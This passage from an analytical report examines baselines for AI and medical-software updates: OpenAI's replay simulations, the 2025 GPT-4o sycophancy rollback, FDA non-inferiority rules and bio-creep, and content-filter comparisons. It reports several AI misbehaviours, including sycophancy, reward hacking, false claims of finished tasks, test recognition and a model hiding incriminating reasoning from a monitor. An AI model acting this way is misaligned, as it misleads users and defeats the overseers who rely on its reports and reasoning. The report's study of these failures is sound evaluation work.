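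These results cover only GPT-5.2 continuing its own old conversations. When the method forecasts a new release, the candidate continues conversations in which another model wrote the earlier replies, and it might recognize from the unfamiliar style that it is being tested.

The comparison also doesn't include Challenging Prompts. Those prompts come from real users too, and OpenAI says that its tests built from production traffic don't have this problem. Simulation predicted directions better than Challenging Prompts, but the tests it beat at going unrecognised were a different set, so combining the two results into one advantage over "traditional evaluations" would be a mistake.

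### Agents that use tools

Replay is much harder for AI agents, which edit files, run programs and send requests over the network. The old files may no longer exist, and letting an untested model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. The researchers therefore used GPT-5.4 to simulate the tools' responses in tests based on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. GPT-5.4 had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only versions of network services.

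They then showed pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated, to another GPT-5.4 model and asked it which was real. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulation was run without these aids, and 49.5% of the time when it was run with them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A more capable judge might still spot differences.

In September 2026, OpenAI used a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks to compare its new GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour. But OpenAI's system card also reports that Astra is better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. If the grader relies on that reasoning, it could miss a larger share of Astra's misbehaviour than of Sol's, which would explain part of the drop in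 flags. OpenAI saw this evasion mostly when it told Astra to avoid monitoring, so the effect in ordinary coding work may be small.

### WildChat as a stand-in for private traffic

Outsiders can't replay ChatGPT's private conversations, but they can replay WildChat, the public collection on which Anthropic matched its classifiers' refusal rates. People contributed the conversations in 2023 and 2024 in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply to 100,000 of these conversations. The WildChat forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private traffic. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, an average error would put the WildChat forecast at about 24 or 4, and the private-traffic forecast at about 18 or 6.

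This is surprisingly good for conversations two or three years old. Predictions from WildChat were also correct 63.9% of the time about which of two models would have the lower rate of a misbehaviour, compared with 50% for guessing. The WildChat prompts elicited calculator hacking from GPT-5.1 at close to the real rate, even though the behaviour did not exist when people wrote the prompts.

Predictions are much less accurate for anything involving tools or longer tasks. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found that errors were about 37 times larger for six categories connected with such work, including fabricated facts and false claims of having finished a task. About two-thirds of the conversations they used had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

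Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for the misalignment categories from 2.5 to 3.1 in the main study, but the difference was not statistically significant. Detection of concealed uncertainty worsened most, since it often depends on knowing what the model wrote to itself before answering.

Outsiders can't use the previous-rate baseline because they don't know the old model's rate in production. Their realistic alternatives to a WildChat forecast are the developer's own report or a synthetic test, so a forecast that is off by a factor of two or three is still useful to them. OpenAI could make a more accurate forecast from its own records.

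Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 judging whether each reply was misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented high-stakes scenarios, and the WildChat and Petri rankings of these models were almost identical. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that Petri's overall score may largely reflect everyday faults such as making things up. A less cautious explanation is that ordinary chats reveal how a model behaves in dangerous situations. They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Replacing GPT-5.4 with o3 hardly changed the ranking, but this doesn't rule out bias because o3 is also an OpenAI model.

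### What old conversations can't show

The simulation replaces only one reply, and users never respond to it, so the candidate model can't lead a conversation somewhere the old model wouldn't have. Simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts in preliminary experiments, but it might still matter for harms that build up slowly. GPT-5.4 encouraged emotional reliance three times as often as forecast, possibly because users grew attached to it over many messages.

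OpenAI says that the method also can't measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages, so it can miss rare disasters. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million conversations. If the simulation found no failures, the true rate could still be as high as about three per million, which is the 95% upper bound given by the rule of three. OpenAI therefore still uses red-teaming and deliberately difficult prompts to test for severe risks, where typical behaviour is a poor guide.

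A new model may also be able to do things that nobody asked of the old one. If the candidate can manage a bank account and its predecessor couldn't, the old conversations will contain few requests to move money, and replaying more of them wouldn't help. All four models in the study were GPT-5-series reasoning models, and the researchers warn that the results are not evidence of how well the method would work after a sudden jump in abilities.

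Some of this becomes visible only when real users talk to the candidate. In August 2026, OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's everyday model, GPT-5.5 Instant. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), one of the replacements, a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol, did significantly worse on self-harm in long conversations with simulated, adversarial users. Online experiments with real users showed no such decline. The offline test may have been too pessimistic, or the harm may have been too rare for the online experiments to detect. OpenAI released the model and said it would keep investigating the discrepancy.

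## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: a replacement that passed its A/B test

In April 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, with an updated version that users had liked in an A/B test. Three days after completing the release, OpenAI began withdrawing the update because it was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them whether or not they were right. The A/B test had used the right baseline, the model being replaced, but it hadn't measured sycophancy.

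### What OpenAI tested before the release

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains such updates. The model writes answers to prompts, several reward signals score the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

The April update combined several changes, including newer data, better use of memory, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

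The update then went through four kinds of checks. OpenAI has published no figures for any of them.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users | Passed |
| Expert testing | How the model feels in use | "Slightly off" |
| A/B test | Ratings, side-by-side preferences, usage | Positive |

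None of the checks before launch tracked sycophancy. OpenAI says its expert testers didn't explicitly flag it either, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told the New York Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the new version's sycophancy (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, 2025). If the employees are right, OpenAI's problem was more that a team's judgement couldn't outweigh good test results than that nobody had noticed the sycophancy.

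OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained immediately. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

### What an A/B test can detect

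Because an A/B test assigns users to the candidate or the incumbent at random, large groups will be similar on average in everything except the model they get. For any recorded outcome $y$, such as whether a user comes back the next day, the estimated effect of switching is the difference between the group averages, with a standard error that depends on the variances $s^2$ and the group sizes $n$:

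$$\hat\Delta = \bar y_{\text{new}} - \bar y_{\text{old}}, \qquad \text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s^2_{\text{new}}}{n_{\text{new}}} + \frac{s^2_{\text{old}}}{n_{\text{old}}}}$$

Suppose each group has 50,000 users, and 61% return with the new model and 60% with the old one. The standard error of the difference is about 0.3 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The test is strong evidence that the new model makes people return more often, but it doesn't measure whether returning is good for them. A larger test would only give a more precise estimate of the difference in return rates.

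Rare harms are hard to detect even when a company records them. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. In a group of 50,000, that is 35 people. If a new model raised the number to 42, chance could easily explain the difference. Detecting a rise of that size reliably would take about 620,000 users in each group.

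Short tests also miss effects that take time to appear. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first post on the episode, OpenAI says it relied too much on short-term feedback for the update and didn't fully account for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A user may enjoy the praise at first but tire of it by the twentieth conversation, or may stop asking friends for advice because of it.

### How approval favoured the worse model

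Suppose that users approve of answers that are helpful ($h$) and also of answers that flatter them ($s$), but that flattery is bad for them. In a simple model, approval $A$ and actual benefit $W$ are

$$A = h + \lambda s, \qquad W = h - \mu s$$

with $\lambda$ and $\mu$ both positive. An update that increases flattery by $\Delta s$ and changes helpfulness by $\Delta h$ wins on approval while leaving users worse off whenever

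$$-\lambda\,\Delta s < \Delta h < \mu\,\Delta s$$

So the update can win even if it is slightly less helpful than the incumbent.

OpenAI used thumbs-up ratings to help train the update, then used the same kind of ratings to judge it in the A/B test. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI had tested a handful of candidates on users and that the winner, known internally as HH, stood out because people preferred its answers and were more likely to return daily. Like training on thumbs-up ratings, choosing the most popular of several candidates favours flattery. An evaluation can't reveal a flaw in the training signal if it relies on the same signal, which was also the problem with the models that developers both trained and graded using Perspective.

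Independent evidence indicates that approval can reward sycophancy. According to *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026), *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* found that human preference data tends to favour answers that match the user's views over accurate ones. But preferences may not be the main source of sycophancy in every model. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy after each stage of training in several open models. The largest increase generally came from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, and training on preferences added little or nothing. Those models were not trained on ratings from ChatGPT's users, though, so OpenAI's diagnosis could still be correct for GPT-4o.

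*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) suggests that people don't always reward flattery. In its experiment, 1,500 participants made economic decisions, some after chatting with an ordinary chatbot and some after chatting with one told to be more sycophantic. Participants rated the second chatbot slightly less useful (by 0.07 points on a five-point scale) and were no keener to use it again. But the ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, and most replies were only a couple of sentences about matters such as how to invest, so people who discuss their marriage with ChatGPT may want something different. OpenAI also hasn't said how much each change contributed to HH's win, which may have come partly from better memory or fresher data.

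### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception, hallucination and personality issues, as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process, give more weight to expert testing, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even small updates.

The promise leaves a lot to OpenAI's judgement. Its decision to release the new GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026 despite worse offline results on self-harm could be sound if the online experiments measured the harmful answers directly and had enough users. The April 2025 test, by contrast, didn't measure sycophancy.

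### GPT-5 against GPT-4o

GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, and this time OpenAI measured sycophancy both offline and in A/B tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the new models with the most recent GPT-4o. On a fixed set of messages likely to elicit sycophancy, where lower scores are better, GPT-4o scored 0.145, the everyday model gpt-5-main scored 0.052 (64% lower), and the reasoning model gpt-5-thinking scored 0.040. In early A/B tests, sycophancy in a random sample of gpt-5-main's replies was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

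The two results support each other because they used the same baseline but different data. However, the online figures are only relative, so they don't show how common sycophancy still was. OpenAI also gives no sample sizes or confidence intervals.

OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training GPT-5. If the same grader produced both this score and the test results, some of the improvement may come from the model learning what the grader misses. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a post on the forum LessWrong, warns that penalising the sycophancy a developer can measure may teach a model to be sycophantic in less noticeable ways. The post still describes the change as a large improvement in the short term. Human graders would be a useful check because their judgement played no part in the training reward.

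### Sycophancy across versions

In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), an AI model played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas in 56 conversations of 20 turns each, and two research assistants graded every reply. In the ordinary ChatGPT interface, GPT-4o showed about three times as much bad behaviour per turn as GPT-5, on a count that included sycophancy, escalation and reinforcement of delusions. But GPT-5 averaged nearly one instance of sycophancy per turn, and was sycophantic more often than it pushed back. These rates don't apply to ordinary conversations, because the prompts were chosen to be difficult.

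The size of the improvement depended on how the researchers accessed the models. GPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly through the API, the connection that software developers use, as in the ChatGPT interface, while GPT-5 behaved somewhat better through the API. Testing only through the API would therefore have exaggerated the improvement for ChatGPT users. GPT-5's API results also reversed between August 2025, when bad behaviours outnumbered good ones by about ten to one, and October, when the ratio was roughly the opposite. GPT-4o's results barely changed between the two tests, so OpenAI most likely changed GPT-5 without renaming it, much as Jigsaw did with Perspective.

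Other companies' models haven't improved steadily either. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) gives average sycophancy scores of 1.43, 1.83 and 1.48 for Google's Gemini 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0. Gemini 3.0 was clearly less sycophantic than its immediate predecessor but no better than Gemini 2.0. Conlon and Schwardmann tested 54 models from eight companies and found no significant trend since 2024, but every model gave more arguments for the user's initial view than against it.

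### Better metrics or absolute limits?

One reading of the April failure is that the incumbent was the right baseline and only the metrics were wrong. GPT-5's release supports this reading, because OpenAI again ran an A/B test against GPT-4o but this time counted sycophantic replies and found a large difference. The same measurement in April would very probably have shown that HH was worse than the version it replaced. Replaying old conversations before release, as OpenAI later did in its deployment simulation, would also have needed a count of sycophantic replies to reveal the problem.

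The other reading is that a release must also meet absolute limits, even if it beats the incumbent. The best evidence for this is the version that OpenAI restored, a March update called GG. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was also sycophantic, and that OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. A candidate slightly less sycophantic than GG would have passed any comparison with it, however well OpenAI had measured sycophancy.

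Suppose a company allows at most 3% of replies to be sycophantic. Its deployed model's rate is 8%, and a candidate replacement's is 6%. The candidate is better than the deployed model but still exceeds the limit, and blocking it would leave users with the worse model. A limit therefore has to apply to the deployed model too, so that the company must also fix or withdraw that model if it exceeds the limit.

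Limits are also harder to set than comparisons, because someone has to decide why 3% is acceptable and 4% is not, and the number loses its meaning if the grader changes. A comparison doesn't need such a threshold, and the same grader can score both models on the same day. A comparison with good metrics is probably enough for mild flattery. A limit makes sense for encouraging delusions or suicide, even if its exact level is somewhat arbitrary, because no gain in coding or popularity should compensate for an increase in either.

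OpenAI doesn't always reject a replacement that does worse than the incumbent on some tests. In the system card's tests, gpt-5-main did significantly worse than GPT-4o on threatening hate and on sexual exploitation. OpenAI released it anyway because it judged the sexual content to be of low severity, and it promised improvements. The decision may have been reasonable, but setting a limit in advance on how much worse a replacement could do would have let outsiders judge whether it was.

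### When users want the incumbent back

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, then reversed the decision within 24 hours after requests from paying customers, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. Some users described the new model as cold. These users preferred the incumbent in August, whereas users in April had preferred the candidate, but the preferred model was the more sycophantic one both times.

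Their objections weren't all about flattery. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 posts from the protest and found signs of a relationship with the model, such as companionship, in 402 of them (27%). Other users objected because they had spent a lot of time learning GPT-4o's quirks and building work processes around it, or because they had lost the choice of model.

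Attachment is a confounder when a company wants to know which model is better. If $q$ is the quality of a model to someone with no history and $a$ is what an existing user loses through the change itself, existing users' ratings measure roughly

$$(q_{\text{new}} - q_{\text{old}}) - a$$

A better model can lose this comparison if $a$ is large. To separate $a$ from model quality, a company can compare the models among new users, hide the models' names, or run the test long enough for people to get used to the replacement. Hiding the names works poorly with someone who has talked to GPT-4o every day for a year and recognises its style.

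In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, participants who didn't know which model they had were 5.6 percentage points more likely to want GPT-5.2 again than GPT-4o. This suggests that GPT-4o had no general advantage, at least for economic decisions. It doesn't show that the protesters were wrong in August, because GPT-5.2 came later, after OpenAI had made its models warmer in response to complaints.

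Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested the complaint about coldness with 14 scripted emotional conversations. GPT-4o averaged 8.73 out of 10 for empathy and GPT-5-mini averaged 8.83, which was not a significant difference. GPT-5-mini was better at recognising crises but more often gave advice best left to professionals. The result is weaker than it looks because the Keemans' own software did the scoring and nearly every score was close to the maximum. They also tested the small GPT-5 model, and did so through the API, where GPT-4o behaves differently from the version its users missed.

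OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. OpenAI (2026) justified this partly by noting that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That figure has the opposite bias, since most people use whatever model a service gives them by default, and OpenAI had restored GPT-4o in response to paying subscribers, a minority of users. Even 0.1% of the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had in late 2025 would be 800,000 people.

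The loss $a$ also harms those people, even though it doesn't show which model is better. It is a reason to give them notice and a transition period, which OpenAI says some subscribers had asked for. It is a weaker reason to keep the old model indefinitely, especially if people are attached to its flattery. Commercial pressure makes this distinction hard to maintain. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

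## Updates to medical software: how small losses accumulate

OpenAI didn't publish a limit on how much worse GPT-4o's replacement could be. Medical researchers often set such a limit before they test a new treatment, and makers of medical software can do the same for updates. But even if each update stays within the limit, the total loss over many updates can exceed it.

ContaCT is a program that checks brain scans for blocked arteries and alerts a specialist if it finds one. In its manufacturer's study, it had a sensitivity (the medical term for recall) of 87% and a specificity (the share of scans without a blockage that it correctly cleared) of 89%. The manufacturer could retrain it on new scans every month. Some of these updates might make it worse, but a full regulatory review of each one would be slow. In 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed that companies get an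 update procedure approved in advance and then follow it without further review. The proposal did not specify how to decide which updates to accept. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) compared several possible rules in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* and found that the results depended heavily on which earlier version each update had to match.

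### The non-inferiority test

If every update had to be better than the version in use on every measure, companies couldn't make useful changes such as halving the false alarms at the same sensitivity. A non-inferiority test is more lenient. It checks whether a candidate is worse than its comparator by no more than a margin $\epsilon$ fixed in advance. If $m_{\text{old}}$ and $m_{\text{new}}$ are the two sensitivities, the test starts from the assumption that the candidate is too much worse,

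$$H_0:\; m_{\text{new}} \le m_{\text{old}} - \epsilon$$

and the candidate passes only if the data rule this out. In practice, the whole confidence interval for $m_{\text{new}} - m_{\text{old}}$ has to lie above $-\epsilon$.

A non-inferiority test requires evidence that the candidate is not worse than the baseline by more than a set margin. A candidate can pass an ordinary significance test just because the study was too small to detect a difference. In the Microsoft replay, for example, dropping the prompt check caused no significant rise in harmful responses. But the confidence interval extended to a rise of at least 6%, so the change would have failed a non-inferiority test with a margin of 5%.

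Non-inferiority tests come from drug trials, where doctors often can't ethically give a placebo to patients who need treatment. Instead they compare the new drug with an existing one, and if the new drug isn't much worse, they conclude that it works. This assumes that the existing drug still works as well as it once did, and that the trial could have detected a difference between the two. If bacteria have become resistant to the existing antibiotic, a new one can match it and still be useless. If patients forget to take their pills, both drugs will look about equally good, so running a trial carelessly makes it easier to pass.

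Software has the same problems. Suppose an algorithm found 95% of tumours when it was new but finds only 85% on the scanners that hospitals use today. An update that finds 84% is non-inferior to today's performance with a margin of 2 points, but much worse than the 95% that doctors think they are getting. The test cases can also be too easy. If an update finds 6 points fewer of the difficult tumours but still finds all the obvious ones, a test set where two-thirds of the tumours are obvious will show a loss of only 2 points.

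### Five small losses

Suppose that both assumptions hold, the margin is 2 points, and five successive updates each lose 1.5 points of sensitivity.

| Version | Sensitivity | Loss from previous version (points) | Loss from original (points) | Missed cases per 1,000 patients with the disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.0% | – | – | 50 |
| Update 1 | 93.5% | 1.5 | 1.5 | 65 |
| Update 2 | 92.0% | 1.5 | 3.0 | 80 |
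| Update 3 | 90.5% | 1.5 | 4.5 | 95 |
| Update 4 | 89.0% | 1.5 | 6.0 | 110 |
| Update 5 | 87.5% | 1.5 | 7.5 | 125 |

Every update is within the margin $\epsilon$ of its predecessor, but the last version misses two and a half times as many patients as the original. This accumulation of small losses is called baseline drift, or bio-creep. When each update is compared only with the one before, $k$ updates can lose up to $k\epsilon$ in total. Comparing each update with the original instead limits the total loss to $\epsilon$, and the second update in the table would fail that test. Something similar can happen across AI developers if each judges its own risk against what its competitors have already released.

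The table shows true sensitivities, but a real test can only estimate them from a sample of patients. Suppose that two versions disagree on 4% of patients with the disease, and the company tests both on 800 such patients. An update exactly as good as its predecessor would pass about 80% of the time, but one 1.5 points worse would pass only about 10% of the time. Five such losses in a row would therefore be unlikely if the company submitted only five updates. But if it submitted ten updates that were each 1.5 points worse, and tested each on new patients, it would have about a two-thirds chance of getting at least one approved.

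Collecting more data doesn't prevent drift. With 12,500 patients, an update that is 1.5 points worse would pass about 80% of the time, because the test would correctly show that the loss is within the margin.

### Which earlier version should an update have to match?

Feng and colleagues use a stricter rule than plain non-inferiority. An update from version $f$ to version $f'$ is acceptable if it is non-inferior on every measure and better on at least one:

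$$m_k(f') \ge m_k(f) - \epsilon_k \;\text{ for every } k, \qquad m_k(f') > m_k(f) \;\text{ for at least one } k$$

Performance can still drift downward over several updates. With a margin of 5 points for both sensitivity and specificity, a company could submit an update that loses 2.5 points of sensitivity and gains 1.25 points of specificity, then one that gains 1.25 points of sensitivity and loses 2.5 points of specificity. Each update is acceptable compared with its predecessor, but together they leave the program 1.25 points worse on both measures.

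They simulated six policies. "Fixed" allows no updates and "Blind" allows all of them. "Reset" compares each update with the latest approved version, and "Baseline" compares it with the original. "BAC" and "BABR", named after the error rates they control, compare each update with every version approved so far.

The table shows average results from two of the simulations. In one, the company kept submitting updates that traded sensitivity against specificity at a net loss, as in the example above. In the other, the proposed updates improved for 15 time steps and then alternated between ten steps of decline and ten of improvement. The Fixed row gives the sensitivity of the original version.

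| Policy | Updates approved (steady decline) | Final sensitivity (steady decline) | Updates approved (rise and fall) | Final sensitivity (rise and fall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0 | 78.8% | 0 | 69.7% |
| Reset | 8.9 | 71.5% | 2.7 | 80.1% |
| Baseline | 1.2 | 77.9% | 42.4 | 74.9% |
| BAC | 1.0 | 77.8% | 1.9 | 79.9% |
| BABR | 0.9 | 77.7% | 1.9 | 79.9% |
| Blind | – | – | 98.0 | 71.1% |

In the simulation of steady decline, Reset, which compares each update only with the latest version, approved nearly nine updates and lost about 7 points of both sensitivity and specificity. The other policies that tested updates lost about 1 point. But when the updates rose and fell in quality, Reset did slightly better than any other policy. Baseline ended 5 points behind it because the original was so poor that almost any later version could match it, including versions far worse than the one in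 use. BAC and BABR did well in both simulations because they required each update to match the original and every approved improvement on it.

### Controlling errors over many updates

Even with the right comparators, repeated testing leads to mistakes. If each bad update has a 5% chance of passing by luck, a company that submits 20 of them can expect to get one approved. BAC (for "bad approval count") therefore treats the risk of a wrong approval as a budget. If the test of the update proposed at time $t$ has a false approval rate of at most $\alpha_t$, the policy chooses these rates so that

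$$\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{window}} \alpha_t \le \alpha$$

Feng and colleagues set $\alpha = 0.2$ and used a window of 15 time steps, which limits the expected number of bad approvals in any window to 0.2. With one proposal a month, that would be at most about one bad approval every six years on average. When a test leaves the window, its share of the 0.2 becomes available again.

Comparing an update with several earlier versions doesn't use up the budget any faster than comparing it with one. BAC starts with the oldest version and stops as soon as the update fails a comparison. Since an update has to pass every comparison, BAC can run each one at the full $\alpha_t$.

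BABR ("bad approval and benchmark ratios") gives companies more budget if they make real progress. A version becomes a new benchmark if it is shown to be better than the previous benchmark on at least one measure and worse on none. With $B$ new benchmarks in the window, the limit rises from $\alpha$ to $\alpha(1+B)$. Feng and colleagues chose not to reward approvals, because if they did, a company could earn budget by alternating between two nearly equal versions.

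These safeguards also delay good updates. In a simulation where the company retrained its program on steadily growing data, sensitivity started at 57.4% and ended at 95% or more under every policy that allowed updates. But average sensitivity over the whole period was 92.2% if every update went through, 84.0% under Reset and 82.5% under BAC. Testing updates at all caused most of the delay, and BAC, the stricter policy, added relatively little.

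Feng and colleagues acknowledge that BAC and BABR can't control errors indefinitely without becoming much slower to approve improvements. They suggest that experts could do a full review every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between. Their evidence comes entirely from simulations, in which the correct diagnosis is available at once. In one of their examples, a blood test that predicts cancer, the correct answer may take 30 months to arrive. A company that updated such a test every month would have released many newer versions before it knew how well the first one had worked.

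### When the patients change

The error control also depends on the versions keeping roughly the same ranking over time. In one simulation, every proposed update was on average worse than the version in use, but some looked better at certain moments. BAC approved some of these, and sensitivity averaged 68.7% over the whole period, compared with 71.2% with no updates.

Feng (2020) addresses this problem in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*. Her method starts with many approval strategies, from very cautious to very optimistic, and gives more weight to those that have recently worked well. It can also abstain from making a prediction, for example by leaving the case to a doctor. If each abstention has a fixed cost $\delta$, and the loss from a prediction is between 0 and 1, the method guarantees that

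$$\text{average loss} \le \delta + \epsilon$$

With $\delta = 0.10$ and $\epsilon = 0.02$, the average loss over the whole period would be at most 0.12, even if every update the company submitted was bad. In simulations, the method learned to abstain more when performance often dropped and to approve good updates quickly when conditions were stable.

This guarantee is an absolute limit, like the one on sycophantic replies in the GPT-4o discussion, so it doesn't depend on any earlier version of the software. Feng points out that existing methods for handling changing conditions only guarantee results close to those of the best available sequence of updates, and all the available updates could be terrible.

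The guarantee holds only if changes from one period to the next stay within a known bound and someone correctly labels a sample of current patients in every period. It also covers only the average, so a bad month can still occur. Abstaining is useful only if a doctor has time for the extra cases.

### What US regulators ask for

Since December 2022, US law has allowed a manufacturer to make significant changes to a device without a new application if they follow a predetermined change control plan that FDA has authorised. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends three parts for AI software:

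- a description of the planned changes
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, with acceptance criteria fixed in advance
- an assessment of their benefits and risks, including the cumulative effect of making all of them

FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025 with the same title and the same three parts. The guidance isn't legally binding, but an authorised plan is. A manufacturer who departs from the plan may need a new application and can face seizure of the product or an injunction.

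Under the 2024 text, the manufacturer should compare each new version with both the original device and the last modified version. If an update fails the acceptance criteria and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release the update. In one of FDA's hypothetical examples, the manufacturer of an alarm for intensive care patients wants to reduce false alarms, and has to show that sensitivity stays within a non-inferiority margin of the original device's.

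Comparing each update with both the previous version and the original would prevent most of the drift in the simulations, but some could still occur if the manufacturer used the same 2-point margin for both. Suppose sensitivity starts at 95%, rises to 98%, and then falls to 96.5%, 95% and 93.5%. Each fall is less than 2 points, and no version is more than 2 points below the original, but patients end up with a version 4.5 points below the best they had. BAC would have blocked the fall to 95% because it also compares each update with the 98% version. A manufacturer could get most of this benefit by adding the best version so far as a third comparator.

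The original version used for comparison can also change. Many manufacturers get clearance by showing that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has a change control plan, the law requires them to compare the new device with the version FDA authorised before any changes were made under the plan. This stops manufacturers from using a version that has drifted under the plan. But once FDA has cleared a modified version in a later application, other devices can be compared with that version. Devices could therefore still drift over a series of clearances, though much more slowly and with an FDA review each time.

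FDA also asks manufacturers how they will keep their test data relevant as patients and clinical practice change, and whether the standard for a correct diagnosis differs from the one used for the original authorisation. If it does, the manufacturer has to retest the original version by the new standard. The agency also asks how the manufacturer will avoid bias if it reuses the same test data many times. A developer who sees the results of 20 updates on one test set can learn which changes raise scores on that set, and later updates may pass without being any better for patients.

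International regulators have since agreed on similar principles. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) says in *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) that changed software should continue to meet the performance requirements of the previously authorised version. It also calls for manufacturers to test changes both individually and in aggregate, where applicable. A fixed requirement limits how far performance can fall, but it may be well below what the software achieves. If the requirement is 90% and the software achieves 95%, updates could lower performance by 5 percentage points and still meet the requirement.

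### A frozen original for a content filter

A content filter that is updated every month could accumulate small losses in the same way. The company could guard against this by keeping the original filter and running it on the same items as each candidate. But harmful content changes faster than most diseases, partly because people try to get past the filter. In this invented example, a platform allows recall to fall by at most 2 points, with all three filters set to the same false positive rate.

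| | Recall on posts from the launch year | Recall on current posts |
|---|---|---|
| Original filter | 90% | 70% |
| Filter in use | 88% | 85% |
| Candidate | 80% | 84% |

On current posts, the candidate easily beats the original, but so would a filter with a recall of 71%. The original has become too weak on this content to be a useful baseline, so the comparison that matters is with the filter in use. On posts from the launch year, the candidate scores 10 points lower than the original, probably because its developers trained it mostly on recent content. This loss may not matter if the old slang is gone for good, but it matters a lot for content that only the filter is keeping away, like the scam links discussed earlier.

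Policy changes are harder to handle. If a platform decides to allow news photos of war injuries, the original filter's correct flags on those photos become false alarms, and every candidate trained on the new policy looks better by comparison. The platform can keep using the original for the rules that haven't changed and start a new reference for the rest. If the original is a model like gpt-oss-safeguard, the platform can also give it the new policy.

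Sometimes the original classifier can't run with the new language model. A linear probe like Anthropic's is tied to one language model and generally won't work on its successor. Anthropic could still keep the old probe and the old language model and run them together on stored conversations.

It seems best to keep both comparators and use them for different decisions. If a candidate does worse than the filter in use on current content, the company shouldn't switch. If it matches the filter in use but does worse than the original on content that could return, the company should find out which update caused the loss. The company also needs a rule for replacing the original when it becomes obsolete. A good one, suggested by BABR's benchmarks, is to adopt a new reference only after it has clearly beaten the old one, because adopting whatever filter is in use would bring back the drift.

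Neither comparator helps if attackers learn to evade all the filters at once. If recall on current posts fell to 50% for the original and 60% for the filter in use, a candidate with 59% would still pass. An absolute minimum, as in Feng's second paper, would catch this. But her guarantee would be hard to apply here, because one new jailbreak can change the traffic by more than any bound set in advance. Abstaining is also harder for a chatbot, because there is usually no human to review the conversation before it answers.

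For the most dangerous content, the main obstacle may be a shortage of examples. With 800 harmful items, under the same assumptions as for the 800 patients, an equally good candidate would usually pass with a 2-point margin. A company with only 100 realistic requests for help with a weapon would need a margin of nearly 6 points. If each update were compared only with the one before it, five updates could then lose almost 30 points.

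## Safety policies of AI developers: which baseline counts for risk

The FDA asks manufacturers to compare an update with earlier versions of the same device. The safety frameworks of several AI developers let them compare a new model with competitors' models instead. These frameworks are voluntary policies on the safeguards a model needs before further training or release. If a rival has released an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards, these developers may weaken their own, on the grounds that this would add little to the risk the world already faces.

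### Marginal and absolute risk

Absolute risk is the total amount of risk, and marginal risk is the difference from a baseline. If $R(B)$ is the yearly probability of a catastrophe in a baseline world $B$, and $R(B+m)$ is the probability once model $m$ is also available, the marginal risk of the model is

$$\Delta = R(B+m) - R(B)$$

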